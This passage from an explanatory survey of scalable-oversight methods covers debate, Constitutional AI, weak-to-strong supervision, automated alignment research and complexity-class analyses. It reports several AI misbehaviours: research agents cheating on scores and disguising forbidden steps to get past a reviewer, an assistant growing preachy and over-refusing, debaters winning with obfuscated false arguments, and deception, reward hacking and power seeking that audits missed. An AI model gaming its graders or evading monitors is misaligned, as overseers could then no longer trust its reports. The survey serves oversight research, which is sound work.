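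Without such checks, questioning a single model may do more harm than good. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measured how much higher a judge scored a model for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. On 100 school mathematics questions, this advantage was smaller when the judge, GPT-4o-mini, could question the model than when the judge read a single argument or ignored the model. The test was small and the judge was weak, but the result supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to count only passed checks as evidence, and not the model's explanations.

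The researchers have not yet tested the protocol with people. In simulations with a second language model as the verifier, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the verifier rejected most of the deliberately wrong answers.

### How the two schemes differ from debate

All three schemes reward a model for being convincing, but they differ in what else they reward and in when they involve a person.

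| Scheme | Who is rewarded for what | When a human is consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Each debater, for beating the other | At the end of a debate, to decide who won, though a reward model can judge most debates |
| Market making | The trader, for moving the prediction in either direction; the predictor, for matching the overseer's final view | At the end of a run, to give that final view |
| Prover-verifier game | The prover, for convincing the verifier of a solution that fits its role; the verifier, for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones | After training, to test whether people can follow the solutions |

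In market making, the trader has no side to defend, so it can attack its own earlier argument as soon as doing so earns it more reward. In a prover-verifier game, the helpful and sneaky provers never answer each other, and the verifier scores each solution separately. An easily misled overseer can make the training signal wrong in debate and market making. That can't happen in a prover-verifier game, because the signal comes from known answers. For the same reason, the game can't directly train a model on questions that nobody can answer yet.

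## Schemes in which AI judgement replaces most of the human's

In a prover-verifier game, known answers replace human judgement. When there are no known answers, developers can still avoid most of the human labour. People supply a small amount of judgement, such as a list of principles or a first batch of labels, and models make the thousands of individual decisions that follow. The learner is then trained only on a model's interpretation of what the overseer wants. Developers therefore need to know where human judgement still affects training, and how they would notice if it stopped having an effect.

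### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They started from a model that had learned from human feedback only to be helpful, and which would therefore often comply with harmful requests. In the first phase, this model corrects itself:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
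2. The system draws one of 16 written principles at random, and the model criticises its own answer by that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer. It goes through steps 2 and 3 four times per prompt.
4. A model that has so far learned only to predict text trains on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second phase is RLHF with a model in place of the people who would judge harm:

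1. The model from the first phase writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A separate language model, the feedback model, reads both along with a randomly drawn principle. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The feedback model assigns each answer a probability of being the better one.
3. A reward model trains on these probabilities.
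4. The assistant trains on the reward model's scores.

People still made 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, which the reward model learned from along with 182,831 machine comparisons about harm. They also wrote the principles, about 42,000 of the provocative prompts and some sample critiques for the model to follow.

At any given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But the comparison favoured the new assistant, because the older labels came from workers who simply judged harm and rewarded evasive refusals, while workers in the new test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Some of the AI feedback's advantage may therefore come from the newer instructions rather than better judgement.

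Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. In large models, skipping the critique and rewriting the answer directly made no noticeable difference. They kept the critiques partly because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique does little to explain why an answer changed.

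Too much training made the assistant preachy. It scolded users, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to answers that didn't call for it. The researchers saw this by reading the answers, then reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. So people used their judgement twice, when they wrote the principles and when they read the answers those principles had produced. Bai and colleagues warn that a method that needs less human feedback also makes it easier to deploy a system that nobody has properly observed.

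A developer could test whether the principles matter by replacing them with different ones and training again. If the assistant barely changed, the judgement would be coming from what the feedback model had already learned to classify as harmful. In the first phase, using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers. This is only weak evidence that the principles matter little, because many of the 16 were close to paraphrases of one another.

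Principles also specify only what to value. A principle that customers' data must stay private would give the feedback model a basis for choosing between versions of the 40,000-line code change, but the model would still have to find the dangerous pair of functions. The original method is also not recursive, because the feedback model stays the same throughout.

### AI graders in current training

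AI grading against written criteria is now well documented outside Constitutional AI, for example in the training of DeepSeekMath-V2 and in the 2026 work on medical rubrics. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* says that written principles can guide a model only because it has learned notions such as "helpful" and "harmless" from human text.

OpenAI also uses model graders in reinforcement learning, and a recent mistake there shows how a grader can weaken a separate human check. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring programs can read it for signs of trouble. If a grader's score depends on that reasoning, training can teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what led to the answer. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally had access to the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models,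 but argued that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring.

In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally…"*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. That is reassuring about those models. It also suggests that anyone who uses AI graders should keep at least one source of evidence that the grader never scores. Otherwise, a person who checks the grader's work will see only evidence that training has shaped to pass the grader.

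### Passing weak labels up a chain

People can also supply their judgement as labels that train a weak model, which then labels data for a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI with models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family. The small model stood in for a human supervising something more capable.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

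PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and C, the ceiling, is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 90%. The strong model has then recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap between W and C. If it had copied the weak model exactly, it would have recovered nothing.

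On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier system. Reward models did far worse, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This second result is less encouraging for alignment, because ordinary training relies on the reward model to represent human preferences.

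Instead of one large jump, developers can take several small ones. In this procedure, called bootstrapping, a model M₁ labels data for a slightly larger M₂, which labels data for M₃, and so on. Suppose M₁ solves 40% of a set of chess puzzles, and the next three models would reach 50%, 60% and 70% with correct labels. If each step recovers half the gap between teacher and student, the results are:

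| Model | Accuracy of its teacher | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₂ | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| M₃ | 45% | 60% | 52.5% |
| M₄ | 52.5% | 70% | 61.25% |

The chain recovers about 71% of the gap between M₁ and M₄. If M₁ taught M₄ directly and this larger step recovered only a tenth of the gap, M₄ would reach 43%. But if direct teaching also recovered 71%, the chain would have no advantage.

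The experiments fit this arithmetic. On chess puzzles, large jumps recovered a much smaller share than small ones, and a chain with two intermediate models helped substantially. On the language questions, large jumps recovered at least as large a share as small ones. The chain added little there in preliminary tests, and it added nothing for reward models. Burns and colleagues conclude that simple bootstrapping will not be enough to align models much more capable than their supervisors.

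Another method worked much better on the language questions. It gave the strong model an extra reward for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the typical share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Reducing the labels' influence raised accuracy because the strong model already had most of what it needed to answer correctly.

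That is welcome when the weak teacher is wrong about a fact, but less so when the label records a choice that belongs to the overseer, such as how much inconvenience to accept for better privacy. A developer could test for this by training two first teachers that agree on the facts but differ on such a choice, then running the whole chain from each. If both final models made the same choice, the chain would have failed to preserve the overseer's preference.

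This warning can't come from the formula, which can't be calculated without correct answers to measure S and C. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons the real problem may be harder than their version. A very capable model will probably be good at predicting people, so it may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. And GPT-4's training data included a great deal of competent human work on tasks like these, whereas no such examples would exist for work beyond human ability.

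### Refining the examples

A later method brings human judgement back into every round. Ye and colleagues, who had found that preference training gained little from unreliable supervision, proposed *iterative label refinement*. It uses people's comparisons to repair the examples that the model imitates:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not see, since a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its own training data.
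4. Ask an annotator whether the new answer or the old demonstration is better.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the set in one round.

A new model then trains from the original starting point on the whole revised set. This allows large changes, and the new model inherits earlier errors only if they are still in the data.

With small models as annotators, the method beat direct preference optimisation in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Ye and colleagues then tried it with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and at most a minute for each comparison. One person explained a "random forest", which is a method in machine learning, as a forest missing from maps. The model proposed a correct explanation, and another person chose it. Over two rounds, refinement kept improving the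 model, while preference training either improved it slowly or stopped helping early. (GPT-4o did the final scoring, so the measure of success was itself an AI judgement.)

Ye and colleagues also ran the method without the annotator, so that the models' new answers replaced old ones automatically. Performance fell, even though the models were generally more accurate than the examples they had learned from. This could happen if some batches of new answers did more harm than good. For example, if a batch corrected eight mistakes but spoiled 12 answers that were right, accepting all of it would lose four correct answers. Even a fairly poor annotator, who picks the better answer 70% of the time, would accept about 5.6 of the corrections and 3.6 of the spoiled answers, a gain of two correct answers.

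This experiment directly tests whether outside judgement still matters. Other schemes could run the same test by leaving out the human contribution and measuring what changes. In the human study, people picked fewer of the models' answers in the second round. The answers may have become harder for them to judge, or may no longer have been better than the examples, but two rounds are too few to tell.

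### Models that do the research

Automated alignment research moves human judgement further still from the learner. People judge the methods that other models devise for training it, rather than its answers or the labels.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that researchers need only build a system good enough at alignment research to find better techniques, which they can use on its successors. They don't have to solve alignment once and for all. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team, co-led by Leike, to pursue the idea. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years.

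The plan depends on people being able to recognise good research that they could not have produced. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that this may be true when researchers are honestly trying to be right, but training that rewards proposals for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. The ease of checking ordinary research then gives little reason to expect that people can check these proposals.

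Leike has accepted much of this. He expects that unaided people will eventually be unable to tell good AI-written proposals from bad ones that look good, so he relies on people who have AI help with the evaluation. He also notes that these reviewers can safely reject good proposals, because a model can always write more, but must not accept bad ones. This makes the standard easier to meet, since a reviewer can reject anything unclear. The approach still fails if a bad proposal can be made clear and persuasive.

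The objection is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that some alignment work resembles ordinary experimental science. He is reasonably optimistic about this work because companies that want to automate other sciences will have commercial reasons to solve the problem of evaluating it. He worries more about work closer to philosophy or forecasting, where people have a poorer record and there may be no experiment to run. He distinguishes the two kinds by how people can check a result, not by how much thought went into it. For example, astronomers could test relativity even though developing it took extraordinary conceptual skill.

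*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) objects that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors through. A reviewer would then approve a training method for the wrong reasons, and the mistake would affect everyone who used the resulting models.

### From a research puzzle to a production model

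Experiments so far have used only problems with a measurable score. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. A month later, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave agents the same problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results in a forum. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, compared with 0.23 for human researchers.

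A score of 0.97 would mean that the problem of weak supervision was almost solved. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the advantage vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production. An agent working to improve a fixed score can find a method that suits the particular models and data it was given, and people have to try the method elsewhere to learn whether it works there.

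*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the larger study, addressed this weakness with several tests that the agents could not see. The study covered ten failures, each in an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that was prone to it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing how it performed, and train the model for about 30 minutes. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as examples.

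Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when improvement is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%, and failing to improve one benchmark at all would make the geometric mean zero. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The best scores were as follows.

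| Failure | What the model does | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts something it has privately given as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
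| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains also nearly always appeared in Petri, an automated audit in which one model plays out difficult conversations with the model under test. These results are much better evidence than a high score on the original benchmarks. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive the further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally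 go through.

The comparison with people is weaker, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

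Two further results suggest that human guidance on the initial research direction did not measurably help, but the choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. Runs that began from a researcher's idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise.

A monitoring system found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden step to get past the reviewer. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

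The final experiment was close to the recursive case. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to devise training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by one general index. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

This is a striking result for so little data, but it is less impressive than it looks from the two figures. The early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet was also trying to raise the Petri score, which had been an independent test in the main experiments. Picking the best of 50 attempts on the same audit makes the winner look better than it is. The experiment was also a single step between two models of nearly equal ability, and the resulting model did not train another.

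### Failures that nobody has measured

An agent can't reduce a failure that no benchmark measures. For the 40,000-line code change, agents could use past changes with known security faults to search for ways to train a better reviewer. The resulting scores would not measure how well the reviewer catches a kind of fault that nobody had thought to include.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026. Anthropic investigated real-world incidents that arose in its cybersecurity evaluations, and its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that the company's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

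OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar surprise. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

Leike, now at Anthropic, is fairly comfortable with this approach. In Transformer's article he argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, so they don't have to get everything right the first time. Once somebody has turned a failure into a test, automated researchers could speed up the repair. But people first have to notice the failure and be able to recover from it. OpenAI noticed its model's failures while only a limited group inside the company was using the model.

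## How hard a question each scheme could settle in principle

Experiments test a scheme with particular models and judges. In theory, one can instead assume that the models are perfect and work out which problems a person could settle with their help. Irving and colleagues introduced this approach together with debate. They replaced the human judge with H, a fast algorithm that reads a statement and always correctly returns true or false. They also assumed that the models have unlimited computing power and play the debate game perfectly.

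"Fast" has a technical meaning here. If a question is n characters long, an algorithm runs in *polynomial time* when the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially, is about 10³⁰. Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into complexity classes by how much time or memory they require:

- P: an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time.
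- NP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: an algorithm can find the answer in exponential time.
- NEXP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.
- R: an algorithm can always find the answer eventually, with no limit on time or memory.

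Each class contains all the classes above it in the list. (Nobody has proved that NP is larger than P, but most computer scientists believe it.)

### One level for each move

Without a model, H can settle only problems in P. If a model proposes a solution and H checks it, together they can settle problems in NP. Irving and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning, where a person can judge results they could not have produced.

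An opponent extends the range further. Suppose the question is whether anyone could make a program secure by changing at most ten lines. H can test any single attack on the changed program, but there are far too many attacks to test them all. Alice therefore proposes a change, x, and Bob chooses an attack, y. If a secure change exists, Alice can propose it and every attack will fail. If there is none, some attack will defeat whatever Alice proposes, and a perfect Bob will find it. Alice can therefore win exactly when this statement is true of the question, q:

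there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true

A third move would let Alice respond to the attack, perhaps by choosing a service, z, to switch off. The statement would then begin "there is an x such that for every y there is a z". Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the judge settle another level of problems. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE.

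The basic form of debate can't settle questions outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who should win by trying every possible debate, and it would need only enough memory for one transcript at a time.

PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps if its state is short enough to write down. The debate for simulations doesn't work well when chance is involved, because a dishonest Alice could choose a plausible outcome at every step and still reach an extremely unlikely result. If she claims that 100 coin tosses in a row landed heads, Bob can't point to a false step, since any one toss may land heads. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

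### Counting primes

There are 82,025 prime numbers below 2²⁰. A judge who counted them one at a time would have to test more than a million numbers. In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice states the total and the number of primes in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

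Suppose Alice claims one prime too many and always places the extra one in the upper half:

| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 | 82,025 | 82,026 |
| 1 | 524,288 to 1,048,575 | 38,635 | 38,636 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 18 | 1,048,572 to 1,048,575 | 1 | 2 |
| 19 | 1,048,574 to 1,048,575 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 only | 0 | 1 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 1,048,575 is prime. The number ends in 5, so the judge can see that it isn't prime, and Bob wins. The judge has checked 20 sums and tested one number. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have found no false figure to challenge.

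For numbers with up to 200 binary digits, the judge would need to check only 200 sums. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is more than any real model could carry out.

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes and Christiano consider debaters who can count primes exactly in small ranges but only estimate the count in large ones. If Alice's total is too high by eight, she can spread the excess over the range so that every figure looks plausible. Bob then has to guess which half to attack, and each guess discards about half of the excess. After three guesses, about one false prime is left. After ten more, the chance that it is still in the disputed range is about one in a thousand, so Alice will probably win with an obfuscated argument for a false total.

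### Beyond debate

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extended the analysis to other schemes. It defines a scheme as "accessing" a class if, for every problem in the class, the overseer could follow some strategy in training that would make a perfectly trained model answer correctly. The overseer need not be able to confirm the answer. Hubinger moved several schemes up to EXP within a week, and his revised list follows.

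| Scheme | Class | What takes the scheme that far |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of an unaided person | P | The person's own ability |
| Debate | PSPACE | Many alternating moves |
| Amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making | EXP | Questions about any one step of an exponentially long computation |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Questions to saved copies of a debater |
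| Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers | R | References to data of any size |

Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to reach a larger class than the one listed in the table. The proofs also allow uses of a scheme that its designers never intended. For both reasons, the table doesn't rank the schemes by how good they are. In the proof for recursive reward modelling, the overseer scores each answer by how close it is to the one they would have given with the model's help. The learner then gets the highest reward by copying that answer, so the scheme turns into amplification and can reach at least the same class. We learn little from this proof about helpers that write reports on a novel or on a code change.

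Cross-examination helps when part of the argument is too large for the judge to read. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it by counting primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim about two primes is true, but 5 is counted twice because the lower range also contains it. If the range excludes 5, the claim is false. A saved copy of the debater has to choose one meaning without knowing which part of the argument the opponent will attack.

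If a description had only two possible meanings, the opponent could ask which one was intended. But when a computation has an exponentially large memory, a description short enough for the judge could match exponentially many states. Saved copies of a debater can answer questions about single bits of the state. To keep their answers consistent, the debater must in effect fix the entire computation in advance, although the judge will see only a few bits of it.

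Pointers remove the limit on memory because the overseer can look at just the item it needs next, which is enough to carry out one step of any program. The result covers every problem a computer can solve, but only if the model has unlimited memory.

### Long chains of dependence

Irving and colleagues match amplification to the complexity class PSPACE, while Hubinger matches it to EXP. Their results differ because they allow the tree of subquestions to reach different depths.

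For Irving and colleagues, the depth is polynomial. Suppose the overseer wants to know the state of a machine after 2ⁿ steps. If the state is short, the overseer can keep halving the number of steps, as H did with the 64 card shuffles, which gives a tree with n levels. A computer can work through this tree while remembering only one path at a time, which takes polynomial memory.

Halving no longer works if the machine's memory is exponentially large, because the halfway state is too long to write down. But the overseer can still ask what a single memory cell contains at step t. The answer depends on a few facts about step t − 1, and each of these becomes a new question. The questions stay short even when t is very large, since a step number like 2¹⁰⁰ has only 101 binary digits. At step 0, the overseer can read the answer from the original problem.

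The chain from the last step back to the first then has 2¹⁰⁰ links. Hubinger can allow this because he assumes the model has already reached the fixed point, X = Amp(X), where every answer agrees with the answers it depends on. The proof doesn't depend on how long training would take to get there, which would be 2¹⁰⁰ rounds if each round of amplification added one link.

One wrong link can ruin the final answer. Suppose the model is wrong about a single cell at step 1,000. If its answers for all later steps follow correctly from that mistake, it disagrees with the helped overseer on only one question in an astronomically large number, and training on a sample of questions would almost certainly miss it. Even a chain of only a million links has just a 37% chance of having no errors if each link has a one in a million chance of being wrong. In a debate, by contrast, the opponent is rewarded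 for finding the bad step, and 20 halvings are enough to isolate one step in a million if the debaters can describe each state to the judge.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* found its new proofs less convincing than the original proof for debate because the new ones use the schemes to simulate a computer, which the commenter didn't expect anyone to do in practice. In the proof for debate, the models narrow down a disagreement, as they are supposed to do in real use.

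### The cost of being honest

The PSPACE result puts no limit on how much work an honest debater has to do. If arguing honestly takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and lying takes very few, a guarantee that honesty would win with unlimited computing power is of little practical use. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore restricts the honest debater to polynomial time and leaves the dishonest debater unrestricted.

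"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" models a task as a computation of T steps, some of which call for a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. In one version of debate, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs on the order of T log T steps, which isn't much more than doing the task itself. The number of human judgements is constant, so a contract ten times as long needs no more of them.

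This is simple if everyone would judge a clause the same way. When people disagree, Alice has to state the probability that a person would say yes. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

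Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the task must be stable in much the same sense as in prover-estimator debate. If changing every human probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, then the number of judgements needed grows with K². When the result is sensitive to every step, K can be about as large as T, and the debate then saves no human effort.

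A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, a task with K = 1 needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to estimate the probability extremely precisely. A less cautious analysis would probably reduce this number, but the theorem is about how the number grows and isn't an estimate of how many judgements would be needed in practice.

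The result also applies only to work that people could check in full given enough time, and it assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed prover-estimator debate to extend the guarantees to a wider class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems, and notes that prover-estimator debate has only average-case guarantees that rely on a weaker kind of equilibrium.

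### Whether two models are necessary

Computer scientists have known since 1992 that one all-powerful model can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof needs a precise mathematical description of what the checker verifies. Human judgement is a black box that people can consult but can't write out as a formula, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the theorem is false with black boxes. Competition between two models avoids this problem because the judge only has to consult the black box about the step in dispute.

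*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that a single model is enough in two special cases. One is a computation whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. The other is a black box with a strong algebraic structure, which human judgement presumably lacks. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to verify all of them. The approach is therefore a poor fit for the 40,000-line code change, where one bad function can make the whole program unsafe. Unlike debate, though, it doesn't assume that the two sides are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

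### How much the judge has to read

Human time also depends on how much of the debate the judge must inspect. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the smallest number of bits, of the question and transcript combined, that a judge must read to decide correctly.

Their method has the debaters do the judge's checking as well. Suppose the judge would normally follow a procedure made up of s elementary operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The debate continues as follows:

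1. Alice writes down the result of every operation.
2. Bob names one operation whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to a final result that goes against Alice.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, then the result and the two inputs of that operation, which take three more.

If the procedure has 1,048,576 operations, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, is enough for every problem in PSPACE. They also prove that this number can hardly be reduced. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places they might look, so a judge who reads fewer than log₂ n bits can't take account of all n bits of the question.

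The paper gives a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard the problem is. That is the minimum when every bit of the question matters. The upper limit depends on the length of the judge's procedure and would be 43 bits for a procedure of n² operations. Both figures are tiny compared with the length of the transcript.

In the code change, Bob would need only 16 bits to name one of the 40,000 lines. The overseer would still have to understand the line, which could take an hour or require knowledge they don't have. The theorem counts the places the judge looks, and in its setting each holds a single bit whose meaning is already fixed. It also assumes, again, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't combine with the 2023 limit on the honest debater's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both debaters with limited computing power and real language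 models as open problems.

### From perfect models to real ones

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. But the results give them hope that the quality of the human signal need not limit what a model can learn to do honestly.

The algorithm H is a poor model of a person because it both overstates and understates what people can do. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that people can't multiply a trillion numbers, although the problem is in P. People can, however, solve small cases of problems that are thought to lie outside P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as questions get longer, but a human overseer has a fixed amount of time and attention. Another commenter noted that an AI system could far surpass people while still solving only problems in P, for example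 by inventing a fast new way to calculate a wind turbine's efficiency.

People also make mistakes, which H never does. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first error. The debaters narrow the dispute to one short inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either might still see that the conclusion follows from the premises, much as one can follow a syllogism about invented animals. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do this reliably when a skilled opponent has chosen the wording. An overseer who misjudges 5% of such steps would give the wrong verdict in 5% of these debates, even if the models were perfect.

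The assumption of perfect play raises a more basic difficulty. One reader of Hubinger's post argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, at least for long questions, so nobody can build the perfect models that the proofs describe. A safety argument that rests on how perfect models would behave doesn't establish that the models developers train will be safe. Another commenter largely agreed, but thought this only meant that researchers should look for guarantees that hold away from the equilibrium.

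*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) starts from a similar observation. Even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE, so a theory of oversight should concentrate on what models can learn. The models people want to supervise may be superhuman because they have learned from far more data than any overseer could read, an advantage that none of the complexity classes from P to R measures.

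## The argument that safety carries over from round to round

The argument that recursive supervision is safe resembles a proof by induction. To prove that every whole number from 1 upwards has some property, a mathematician shows that 1 has it and that if any number has it, the next one does too. Leike and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply to a series of agents. If reward modelling produces trustworthy agents and the errors stay within bounds, the first agent helps train a trustworthy second one, the second helps train a third, and so on.

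Developers would then never have to make a very powerful system trustworthy all at once. They would start with a weak one, and in every later round the assisted overseer would be close to the learner in ability. A model is trustworthy in this sense if it tries to do what the overseer wants and has no other aim that would interfere, though it may still make mistakes.

The argument needs five premises:

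1. People can supervise the first model.
2. A trustworthy helper makes the overseer good enough to supervise the next learner.
3. Training passes on what the signal rewards, so a good signal produces a trustworthy learner.
4. Errors stay bounded, however many rounds there are.
5. The helper and the learner do not fail together.

The argument needs a premise about errors because models are trustworthy only to a degree, and a small loss of trustworthiness in each round could add up to a large one. A mathematical proof needs no such premise, because a statement about numbers is either true or false. Joint failure, where the helper overlooks exactly the faults the learner makes, matters because it gives the overseer false confidence.

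### A first model that people can judge

Developers can make the starting point as easy as they like, and could even begin with a model that answers at random. The induction requires only some easier material that unaided people judge well, even though they judge hard material badly.

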